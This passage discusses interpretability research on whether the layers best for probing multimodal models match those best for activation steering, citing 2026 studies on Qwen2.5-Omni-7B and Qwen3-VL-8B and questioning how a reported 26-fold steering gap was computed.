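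These results concern changes at image tokens or in text. Late layers can still be a good place to intervene at the last token, where Shin and colleagues made their additions, or in heads that bring information to the words of the answer. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared the best layers for recognising emotions with probes and for steering written replies towards an emotion, using three models that process text, sound and images. The best layers for steering lay between 48 and 74% of the depth in all three models, while the best layers for probing ranged from 29 to 100%. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, steering worked best at layer 20 and probing at layer 27.

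The reported gap in effectiveness is 26-fold, but that figure is based on comparing steering in four layers at once (+0.55 in the probability of joy) with steering in layer 27 alone (+0.02). Steering in layer 18 alone gave +0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, though the margin of error just includes zero.

The layer with the highest probe accuracy can also be the best layer for steering, as *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found at layer 21 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. That probe classified which of seven types of spatial question the model was answering. This differs from recognising an object or action in the picture, because the wording of the question may reveal its type.
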